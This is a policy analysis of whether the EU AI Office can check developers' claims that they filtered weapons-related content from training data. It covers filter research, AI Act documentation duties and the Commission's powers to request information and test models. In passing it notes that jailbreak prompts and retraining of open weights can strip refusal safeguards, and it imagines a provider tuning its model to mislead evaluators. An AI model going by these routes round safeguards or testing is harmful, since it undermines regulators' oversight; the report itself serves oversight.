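# Can the EU verify what AI developers say they filtered from training data?

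## Filtered training data and the EU rules that ask about it

A large language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the text of hundreds of millions of documents, many of them from the web. Data filtering removes selected documents before the model learns from them. Some AI developers say they filter out material that could help somebody make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In the European Union, developers now make such statements to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose models to document for the office, mostly in confidence, how they made them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also demand more information, test the models and impose fines.

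### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete filter for training data, designed to produce a model that knew as little as possible about dangerous biology. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released the code, the data and the resulting models.

The filter first checks every training document against a blocklist of technical terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training set, as about 92% of the pretraining documents did. The rest can go on to a classifier, a small model that the team trained on some 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be hazardous. The filter removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Because looking up words takes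 very little computing and the classifier handles only the remaining documents, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing that went into training.

The team used a classifier as well as a keyword blocklist because keywords also match harmless text. "Pathogen", for example, appears in hazardous protocols and in much ordinary medical writing. In the last phase of training, which used higher-quality and more specialised text, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of the documents. Having the classifier check the documents that the blocklist flagged reduced this to 4.96%.

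Developers also have to choose a filter's threshold. A lower one catches more hazardous text but also removes more harmless science. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at the AI company Anthropic of six kinds of classifier on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An overly aggressive filter mainly reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Two developers can therefore both say they filtered their data when they removed very different amounts, even if they used the same software.

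### Why developers filter, and why outsiders cannot tell

Developers add most safeguards after a model has learned the hazardous material, by training it to refuse questions about that material. O'Brien points out in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the knowledge stays in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A cleverly worded prompt can sometimes extract it. If the weights are open for download, anyone with modest resources can train the refusals away. A model that never learned the material can't reveal it, however the user phrases the question.

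The evidence for this is fairly good, at small scale. Earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps of hostile retraining, or fewer. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. But these models had only 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and the team measured dangerous knowledge with harmless stand-in questions. The filtered models could also still use hazardous information that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool.

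Developers of biological models rely on filtering even more heavily. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it the safeguard of choice in that field. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2 also shows how little an outsider can learn about a filter's effect. Researchers have retrained it on the missing genomes and improved some of its risky capabilities, but the same paper notes that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter.

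That is a favourable case, since researchers could at least obtain the model and retrain it. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of their filter by training models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. A customer or an academic has only the released model, with no unfiltered version to compare it with and usually no access to the training data. If that model fails a question about nerve agents, the cause could be a filter, refusal training or weakness in chemistry. O'Brien writes that he has not seen much communication about data filtering from developers of open models.

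### The AI Act's two tiers

The AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks and other companies can build it into their products. Because that definition is hard to apply, the European Commission offers a rule of thumb in its FAQ that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

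Models with systemic risk form the tier above this. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to belong in this tier, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also decide to place a model below that threshold in the tier, and a provider can contest the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced models.

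Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter per token. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which took roughly 2.3 × 10^22 operations, about a quarter of the lower threshold. The best public evidence on filtering thus comes from models trained with too little compute to meet the Commission's rule of thumb. Evo 2 and ESM3-open probably fall outside the rule too, because they produce biological sequences, though the Commission says the rule is not absolute.

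Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider in the upper tier must also evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Claims about filtering matter most for these risks, because a provider can cite its filter as one reason the remaining risk is acceptable.

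A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence, with its weights public, does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities unless the model carries systemic risk. Developers of open models without systemic risk therefore have the least to document, even though filtering matters most for open models, because their developers cannot monitor what users do or take the weights back.

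### The AI Office, the Code and the calendar

The AI Office is part of the Commission, with no separate legal existence, and supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. It also funds research and promotes the adoption of AI, so its headcount overstates the number of people who could examine a filter. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page puts its staff at more than 125. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports a later figure of more than 140 from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Over 40 of them work in the AI safety unit.

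The Code of Practice explains what the Act's duties mean in practice, which the Act leaves vague. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and it came out on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must show this by other means. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

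artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) shows that filtering comes up in two places in the Code. The standard documentation form covers data curation, and the safety chapter lists filtering as a possible safety measure. Little of what providers write there becomes public, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the safety chapter for this. Signatories must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only if a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk.

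The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change that date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission still describes the dialogues as its "first tool of choice", although Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

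Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats every version that a provider derives from one large pretraining run as the same model, so a version released under a new name in late 2026 may still fall under the 2027 deadline. The pretraining run is also a sensible unit for assessing filtering, because every later version starts from whatever that run's filter let through.

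### What a filtering claim can mean

The statement "We removed weapons-related content from our training data" is ambiguous. It may be a claim about process (the developer ran a filter), coverage (the filter caught most of the material it was meant to catch), or effect (the model has less dangerous knowledge as a result). People easily confuse these claims, and each requires different evidence.

A process claim is the easiest to support, with code and logs, but it establishes very little, because even filtering with a three-word blocklist would make it true. Knowing the share of documents removed helps only a little, since it doesn't show how much of the removed text was hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues report that their blocklist removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, but that figure also includes harmless documents that happened to contain blocklisted words.

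Coverage depends on recall, the share of hazardous documents that a filter catches. Recall is hard to measure because it requires knowing about the documents the filter missed, which nobody has flagged. Chen and colleagues checked samples that their filter had flagged by hand and found the kind of material it was meant to catch. This is useful evidence about how often the filter flags harmless documents, but not about how many hazardous ones it misses. To score their classifiers, they had language models write harmful and harmless documents, so they knew the correct label for each.

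The classifier that did best on the artificial documents had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged documents that are truly hazardous, and a perfect score is 1. This classifier was too expensive to run over the whole collection, so the team used it as a second step after a cheaper one that had scored 0.94. Models trained on data from this two-step filter did slightly better on questions about weapons than models trained with no filter at all. The team suspects that real training documents differ from the artificial ones. A developer could have reported the 0.96 in good faith and still ended up with a model that was no safer, which is the best reason to keep coverage and effect apart.

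Used alone, the classifier that needs less compute lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8% at the chosen threshold. The questions were multiple choice and guessing alone gives 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, which Chen and colleagues report as a 33% reduction. "A third less" and "three percentage points less" both describe this result accurately, but a regulator would probably react to them differently. The filter was tested in an experiment, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that any model on sale went through it.

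### What checking can mean

"Verification", like "filtered", can mean different things. We distinguish three grades of checking below, but our names for them are not legal terms.

In a consistency check, the checker compares a provider's documents with each other and with what is publicly known. For example, they check whether the document counts before and after filtering add up, whether different reports give the same threshold, and whether the claimed effect is plausible given published experiments. This catches careless errors and contradictions, but it will not catch a false account that is consistent.

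Reproduction means that the checker independently produces the evidence again. For a process claim, the checker could run the filter over the documents and compare the results. For a coverage claim, the checker's own experts would label a sample of the documents that the filter kept. For an effect claim, the checker would repeat the tests on the model, and ideally also on an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Anyone with enough computing power can do most of this for *Deep Ignorance*, because the team released the necessary materials.

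To establish provenance, the checker confirms that the model was trained on the documents provided. Reproduction can succeed without this. A checker could run the filter on a clean collection and count the misses even though the provider had trained the model on something else. That mismatch could result from fraud or confusion. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on 500 billion tokens in the main phase and another 50 billion in the final phase, and for one version the team filtered the two phases differently. Someone who inspected only the main-phase data would have missed the specialised text in the final phase.

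Some claims about a model depend less than others on knowing what data it was trained on. For example, testers can find that a model knows little about nerve agents by testing the model alone. To attribute this to filtering, they also need evidence that the model was trained on the filtered data.

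## What developers must tell the AI Office about filtering

Evidence about training data has to come first from the provider, because no outsider watched the filter run. Under the AI Act and the Code of Practice, providers can describe a filter to the AI Office in three places: the technical documentation, the Safety and Security Model Report, and a fuller description of safety measures that they keep on file. The office has to request all of these except the Model Report.

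### The technical documentation

Annex XI of the Act lists what providers must include in the technical documentation they keep under Article 53. According to the copy on the website Springlex, this includes "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", as well as the number of data points and their scope and main characteristics. Filtering appears here only as an example of a curation method. Because developers also filter out duplicates, spam and garbled text, a provider could describe its filtering at length without mentioning weapons.

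The second section of Annex XI lists the extra documentation that the law itself requires for models with systemic risk. According to the copy on the website of DATUREX, a data protection firm in Dresden, it covers evaluation strategies and results, adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning, and the system's architecture. None of this concerns the choice of pretraining data.

The Code of Practice turns the annex into a questionnaire, the *Model Documentation Form*, which includes recommended lengths for many of the answers. A provider could describe a safety filter in three of its fields. The data curation field is for a general description of how the provider turned raw data into training data, with a recommended length of 300 words. Its only example of filtering is the removal of advertisements. The second field, with a recommended length of 400 words, covers any methods for detecting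 data sources that are unsuitable for the model's intended uses. Its examples are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data that the provider may not lawfully process. The list is open, so weapons-related text would fit there, but the form doesn't prompt the provider to mention it. The third field covers how the provider obtained and selected its data, with a recommended length of 300 words.

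That makes a thousand words to describe how a provider collected, cleaned and screened what may be trillions of tokens. Providers can write more, or much less. A company that had used the filter from *Deep Ignorance* could describe it in one sentence as a keyword list and a classifier, without giving any figures.

The form does require one relevant number, the size of the training data, which the AI Office receives to two significant figures. This number covers only the data the provider used, so it doesn't show how much a filter removed. Even if providers reported the size before and after filtering, the rounded figures would be too coarse. The form's example, 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, is rounded to the nearest trillion. A filter could remove more text than the 550 billion tokens of the *Deep Ignorance* training set without changing that figure.

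The form also has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash (a digital fingerprint of the model file). This evidence can link the form to the model the provider released. No field links the model to its training data, and checking provenance would require that link. The form's "data provenance" entry is a set of tick boxes for broad types of source, such as web crawling or user data.

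AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), an archive copy of the chapter that contains the form, requires signatories to have the documentation ready when they place a model on the market. They must keep it up to date and retain earlier versions until ten years after the launch, so a signatory can't quietly replace an old account of its filter with a better one. They hand the documentation over only if the AI Office requests it. According to the form, the office must state its legal basis and purpose, and can request only the items it strictly needs for its tasks at that time. This makes it hard for the office to routinely collect complete files from every provider. However, it can ask for more than the form covers, because signatories also agree to supply any additional information it needs.

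Companies that build products on the model receive even less of this information. They get the field on data curation but not the one on unsuitable sources, so a provider could describe its safety filter to the AI Office without telling its customers about it.

### The Model Report

The Model Report is more promising because it is about safety. According to the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a signatory writes this report before placing a model with systemic risk on the market, to explain to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable.

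The chapter doesn't require anyone to filter. Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations and gives eight examples, the first of which is filtering and cleaning training data. Its illustration of filtering is removing records of reasoning that misrepresent how a model reached its answer, which concerns the model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. Filtering out dangerous biology would also qualify, but a signatory may leave its data alone and rely on refusal training or on monitoring what users do. Its mitigations must be robust enough against attempts to defeat them, such as retraining the model, and it must consider how it will release the model. For open weights, these requirements favour filtering, since refusal training is easy to undo.

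A signatory that does filter for safety can describe the filtering in several parts of its Model Report. Under Measure 7.1, it gives a high-level account of how it developed the model, including the training data, and how that development differs from that of its other models on the market. If a company had dropped a filter since its previous model, the change would belong here. Under Measure 7.2, it justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.3(2) applies most directly, since under it the signatory must describe all the safety mitigations it has implemented, how they meet the standard in Measure 5.1, and their limitations.

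Because Samwald and colleagues wrote "all", a signatory cannot omit any filter that it treats as a safety mitigation. But the signatory decides whether a filter is a safety mitigation or ordinary data cleaning. A company that excluded low-quality websites, and some hazardous material with them, could reasonably call this cleaning and leave it out of the safety section.

The duty to describe limitations could be more revealing. Chen and colleagues' two-step filter did not reduce their models' knowledge of weapons. A signatory with a result like that could hardly describe its filter's limitations honestly without mentioning it. But it would only have such a result if it had trained comparison models on unfiltered data, which the chapter doesn't require.

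Under Measure 7.7, signatories give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They can redact only what national security laws require them to, not commercial secrets. Most accounts of filtering shouldn't need such redactions, though a list of terms for detecting nuclear weapons material, for example, might include restricted information.

The full report can also arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith. In that case, the signatory must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and any material changes to the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5). The interim report can omit the training data and the list of mitigations, which come under Measures 7.1 and 7.3. For about three weeks after a launch, the office may therefore have the provider's conclusion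 that its model is safe enough without a proper description of the filter that helped justify that conclusion.

After a model's launch, Samwald and colleagues require a signatory to update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. If the justification depended on a filter, discovering that the filter had missed a large collection of virology protocols would require an update. It is too late to repair a pretraining filter at that point, so the provider would have to add other safeguards or train a new model. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

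For the same reason, the AI Office would benefit from hearing about filters before training starts, but it gets only hints. Signatories send it their safety frameworks, which describe in general terms the mitigations they would need once a model reaches each level of risk. A signatory can add refusal training after tests show that a model has reached a given level, but it has to filter pretraining data before it trains the model. Each Model Report also describes in general terms new mitigations that the signatory intends to use in future versions and more advanced models, and these could include a planned filter.

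### The fuller description on file

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a "detailed description" of their safety mitigations for at least ten years after launch and to give it to the AI Office on request. The Model Report, which the office receives automatically, needs only a "description", so the office must recognize when it needs the detailed one and ask for it. Samwald and colleagues don't define what makes a description detailed.

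Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions in assessing and reducing risk, and of their reasons for choosing a method if they rely on it as best practice or the state of the art. The threshold of a safety filter looks like a key decision. Of all the signatories' documents, these records probably come closest to showing how a filter worked. However, signatories don't have to keep them in one place and can compile them after the AI Office asks for them. A company that compiles them two years after training may have to reconstruct its engineers' reasons from scattered notes.

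### What none of these texts expressly requires

Checking a filter would take figures and files that the rules don't mention. The table lists the closest requirement for each.

| Evidence about the filter | Closest requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold | Detailed description of mitigations and record of key decisions (Measure 10.1, on request) |
| Recall | Limitations of mitigations (Measure 7.3, in the Model Report) |
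| Number of documents removed | Size of the training data (documentation form, on request) |
| Samples of removed or remaining text | None |
| Filter code | A list of any data-processing code that the provider already makes available (documentation form, on request) |

Samwald and colleagues require raw evidence from tests of the finished model, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office wants them. They have no equivalent rule for training data. They mention reviews of training data only as one of eight optional ways for a signatory to gather background information, and their example is a search for signs that someone has tampered with the data.

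One could argue that the general wording already covers most of the items in the table. A filter's main limitation is the hazardous text it misses, so a description of its limitations should include an estimate of recall. A detailed description should also include the threshold. The signatories also accept that the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, and that they should read the measures in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. On this reading, a company that relies on its filter to argue that a model can't help anyone build a weapon must give the AI Office the figures behind that argument.

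This seems right for the Model Report and for the records under Measure 10.1. It is harder to defend for the documentation form, where the phrase "general description" and the recommended 300 words count against it. Even in the Model Report, a provider could write only that its filter is imperfect and that some hazardous documents probably remain, and claim to have described the limitations. The AI Office wouldn't have to accept this, because following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But someone at the office would have to notice that the numbers are missing and press for them.

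### Companies and models with less to report

The Model Report and the records under Measure 10.1 are requirements of the Code, so they bind only the companies that signed its safety chapter. Companies that aren't on the European Commission's list of signatories include Meta and two large Chinese developers of open models, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If these companies offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, they still have to keep the documentation in Annex XI and reduce the model's risks, but they haven't promised to list every mitigation with its limitations or to deliver that list by the launch. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to submit Model Reports but must find its own way to show that its technical documentation is adequate.

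Signatories that are small or medium-sized companies, or "small mid-caps" that have just outgrown that category, can provide less detail in their Model Reports to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. This is reasonable relief from paperwork, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. A well-funded start-up with few employees could train a model above the systemic-risk threshold and justify describing its filter only briefly.

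Signatories also have lighter duties for a model they consider "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur or have any known difference, including in its safety mitigations, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. A signatory that weakened its filter would have to consider that change. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the signatory has identified, it can skip the six-monthly updates.

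The weak point is the choice of reference model. Samwald and colleagues accept any model that was on the market before they published the chapter in July 2025, if the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The reference model doesn't need its own Model Report, so a signatory could justify a new model by comparing it with an old one whose filter it has never described to the AI Office.

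The documentation has another gap when a company modifies somebody else's model. If the change is large enough to make the company the provider of a new model, its commitments under the transparency chapter cover only the modification, according to the AGORA copy. A company that retrained an open model on a collection of virology papers, for example, would name the original model and describe how it selected the papers, but it wouldn't have to explain what the original developer had filtered out. That explanation would be in the original developer's file, if there is one.

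Some providers may have no documentation of their filtering to give the AI Office, because Article 53(2) exempts open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation duty. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's architecture and usage information as well as its weights, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. Exempt providers also don't have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU or supply documentation to companies that build on the model.

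### The case of gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models show how the exemption can affect a filtering claim. OpenAI released two of them in August 2025, with public weights and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The company states in the model card, the technical description that accompanies a release, that it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o.

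Whether OpenAI has to document this for the AI Office depends on whether gpt-oss is a model with systemic risk. The best public clue is the model card's statement that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. At that speed, 2.1 million hours would amount to about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, or three quarters of the 10^25 threshold. Training runs usually achieve less than half the maximum speed. 8-bit arithmetic doubles that maximum, but at ordinary efficiency the total would still be below the threshold.

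Based on the public figures, gpt-oss is probably a model without systemic risk. But the estimate may be too low, because Recital 111 of the AI Act also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which the 2.1 million hours may not include. The Commission could also decide to place gpt-oss in the upper tier.

If so, OpenAI doesn't have to keep technical documentation on gpt-oss for the AI Office. Signing the Code doesn't change this, because the transparency chapter repeats the exemption and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under these documentation rules, the office then couldn't demand more than the few lines on filtering in the public model card. The documentation for GPT-4o might describe the same filters in more detail, but OpenAI has until August 2027 to prepare it.

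The compute threshold is a poor fit for models with open weights, where filtering matters most. The threshold exists because models trained with less compute are, on average, less capable and so less dangerous, but an open model below it may still be capable enough in biology to make its filter worth checking.

### What the public can read

The open-source exemption doesn't cover the public summary of training content, so OpenAI must publish one for gpt-oss. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers must use the Commission's template and publish the summary by the time they place the model on the EU market. For models placed on the EU market before August 2025, they can omit information that they no longer have or that would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they declare and justify the omissions.

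In the summary, providers name their large public datasets and their web crawlers, say when they collected the data, and list the top 10% of the internet domains from which they scraped text. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a company said it had never collected anything from a certain archive of biology papers, but the archive appeared in its list, the claim would be false. If the company said instead that it had removed the hazardous papers and kept the rest, the list would not help verify this, because it doesn't show which documents remained after filtering.

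The template covers only one kind of filtering, the removal of illegal content. *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, a guide from the compliance software company ISMS.online, explains that providers describe their measures in general terms and don't have to disclose trade secrets or details of their internal practices. Most text that a weapons filter targets, such as virology papers and chemistry textbooks, is legal to publish and read. Such papers and textbooks become a concern only when a model can combine them for someone who intends harm. A provider can describe its filter for this material in an optional field.

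The template has this focus because the summary serves another purpose. The *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* lists copyright and other intellectual property rights among the interests the summary is meant to protect. EU legislators have recognised data cleaning as a safeguard elsewhere, but again for illegal material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, names it as one way to stop AI systems from generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. The regulation did not change Annex XI or Articles 53 and 55, so it added nothing to what providers must document about weapons-related text.

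Under Measure 10.2, signatories also publish a summarised Model Report for some models with systemic risk. It includes a high-level description of the safety mitigations, but signatories can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective. They may have good reason to keep some parts of a filter secret, since a full list of blocked terms would show a malicious user what to supply when retraining an open model. Publishing the filter's recall or the share of documents removed would probably not help an attacker much.

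The AI Office keeps everything else confidential under Article 78 of the Act, which requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They can request only data that they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Providers keep their own documentation for ten years, so their copy will usually be the lasting record of a filter.

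Confidentiality makes it easier for the AI Office to obtain sensitive details, such as a filter's threshold or blocklist, because the provider isn't also disclosing them to competitors. It also means the office gets little outside help. Any researcher can look for mistakes in the filter that O'Brien and colleagues released. But if a provider describes a similar filter in a Model Report, an independent biologist who might notice a missing category of pathogens will normally never see the description.

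## How the Commission can demand information, order tests and impose fines

The Commission can demand more information than a provider chooses to give about its filter, test the model, order changes and fine the provider. An invented case shows how it could use these powers together. A company that has signed the Code of Practice sells access to a model with systemic risk. It states in its Model Report that it filtered all its pretraining data and that the filter caught 95% of the hazardous biology. It gives this as one reason why the remaining risk is acceptable. In fact, its engineers filtered only the main phase of pretraining and forgot to filter the specialised text in the final phase. They also measured the 95% on documents written by a language model, not on real training data.

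### How a doubt reaches the AI Office

Nobody could spot either problem by reading the Model Report, so the AI Office would most likely hear about them from an insider. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool the office set up for people who work for or with providers, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can report anonymously and answer the office's follow-up questions through the same secure inbox. An engineer could use the tool to report which files the filter never processed.

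Outsiders have weaker ways to raise concerns. A company that builds products on the model can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) of the Act, but it may not know enough to do so because it doesn't receive the provider's account of how unsuitable sources were screened out. The office also has a complaints tool for the general public, but it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. A biologist who found that a supposedly filtered model could give detailed information about pathogens would have to reach the office some other way.

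The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a provider a request for information. The panel has to substantiate its case, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks. Even then, the Commission may decline.

### From dialogue to formal request

The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making any formal request, but does not require it. If the company in the invented case had made an honest mistake, a dialogue might be the quickest solution, because the company could check its records, find the unfiltered text and correct its report. But a dialogue would also give a deceptive company time to alter those records. The office can order companies to keep relevant documents when it supervises AI systems,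 meaning finished products such as chatbots. Articles 91 to 93, which cover the models themselves, do not give it that power.

The Commission doesn't need to suspect a breach before it sends a request under Article 91. It can demand the documentation the provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The additional information matters most for filtering, since the documentation rules don't expressly require figures such as recall. The Commission could ask the company which files its filter processed, and how and on which documents it measured the 95%.

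The word "necessary" limits these questions because the Commission has to connect them to a duty the provider has. OpenAI, for example, probably has no duty to document gpt-oss for the AI Office, so the Commission would find it harder to justify asking about that model's filter than about the amount of computing used to train it, which determines what duties apply.

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 doesn't fix the length of the deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed procedure. It allows a provider to ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission then considers whether a delay would harm the investigation.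 A provider's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

### Why a model provider must answer a "simple" request

Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests to model providers "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because elsewhere in the Act, in Article 75a, a simple request is one that the recipient may ignore. The 2026 amendments added that article to set out the office's powers over certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page, the office can request information about such a system by simple request or by formal decision. When it makes a simple request, the office must tell the company that it doesn't have to reply, but that any reply must be correct and not misleading. A commentary on the legal website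 Mondaq applies the distinction between simple requests and formal decisions to AI systems only, and describes requests to model providers separately.

The text of the Act supports that reading, so a model provider has to answer. Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, under which the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply. The history of the amendments also supports this reading. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, the member states added the exemption for simple requests while negotiating the amendments. The final version places the exemption in the article on AI systems and keeps the 2024 wording of Article 91, so EU legislators had the option of a voluntary request and didn't extend it to models.

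A provider that ignored a request under Article 91 would have only a weak argument against a fine. It could object that the Commission only has to warn it about fines for bad answers, not for silence, much as in a simple request under Article 75a. But the provider "shall supply" the information, and there is an express fine for failing to comply. The word "simple" in the title isn't enough to tell a provider that it doesn't need to reply. If the letter itself had told it so, the provider would have a better defence, because the Commission could hardly fine it for believing the letter.

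### When the Commission can test the model

Suppose the company replies that the filter processed all its data, and repeats the 95% figure. The AI Office still has the engineer's report, and it can now consider testing the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Board cannot veto the test. The office also needs one of two grounds for the test.

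The AI Office can test a model to assess whether the provider complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground covers every general-purpose model, but the office has to ask for information first. Article 92 doesn't define "insufficient". An evasive answer would clearly qualify. An honest answer that doesn't settle the question probably would too, for example if a provider admits that it never measured its filter's recall. Otherwise the office couldn't use this ground to test the models of companies that had never checked their filters.

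The office can also test a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level without first requesting information, but only if the model is one with systemic risk. Article 92 specifically mentions a "qualified alert", a formal warning of such a risk from the scientific panel, as a trigger, but the office can act without one. In the invented case, the office could use either ground. It could test an open model below the compute threshold only for compliance, and the open-source exemption leaves few duties to assess.

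Before requesting access to the model, the office may hold another structured dialogue, this time about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the Commission's reasons. The provider will therefore know roughly what the office doubts before testing begins.

### Access, logging and outside experts

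Under the implementing regulation, a Commission decision requiring access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of that access, and a time limit for providing it. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a provider can't obstruct a test of many thousands of questions by offering a slow connection. Access can range from the interface that customers use to the model's weights, if that is appropriate to the purpose of the test.

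The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This rule addresses a known weakness of outside testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous. It also notes that the Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that involves.

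When testers check a filtering claim, the constraint they are most likely to face is another safeguard. Many companies run a separate program that blocks questions about pathogens before the model can answer them. If the company left this program on, the testers would learn how well it blocks questions but little about what the model knows, so they would have a strong argument that it materially impedes the evaluation. The company might reply that it can't safely switch the program off for outsiders, and the regulation doesn't say how to resolve such a dispute. But the Commission can specify the conditions of access in advance, without waiting for the company to raise the problem.

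The Commission can also require the provider to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that could read the testers' questions would see which pathogens they were interested in. It couldn't repair its pretraining filter in a few days, but it could train the model to refuse those questions, making the model look less knowledgeable than it is. Without the logs, however, the company will have no record of its own if it later wants to dispute the results.

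The AI Office may run the test itself or the Commission may appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. To judge an expert's independence from AI companies, it must consider:

- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
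- any earlier appointment to carry out evaluations for the Commission;
- any contracts with the provider under investigation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

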